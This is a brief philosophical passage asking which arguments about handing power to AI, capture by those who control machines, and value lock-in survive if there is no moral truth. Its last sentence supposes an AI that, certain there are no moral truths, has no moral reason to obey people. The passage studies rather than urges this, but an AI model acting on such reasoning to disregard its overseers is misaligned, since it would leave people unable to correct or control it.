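If there were no moral truth, past moral errors would no longer be a reason to hand power to an AI. Its speed and intelligence would still be reasons, but only if it pursued what people wanted. The worry about capture would remain, because people can dislike being ruled by whoever controls the machines without believing in moral truth. Part of the case against lock-in would also remain, because people who expect their wishes to change have a practical reason not to commit themselves forever.

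Scepticism would not remove Dai's problem either, because an AI that was sure there were no moral truths would have no moral reason to obey people or to disobey them.
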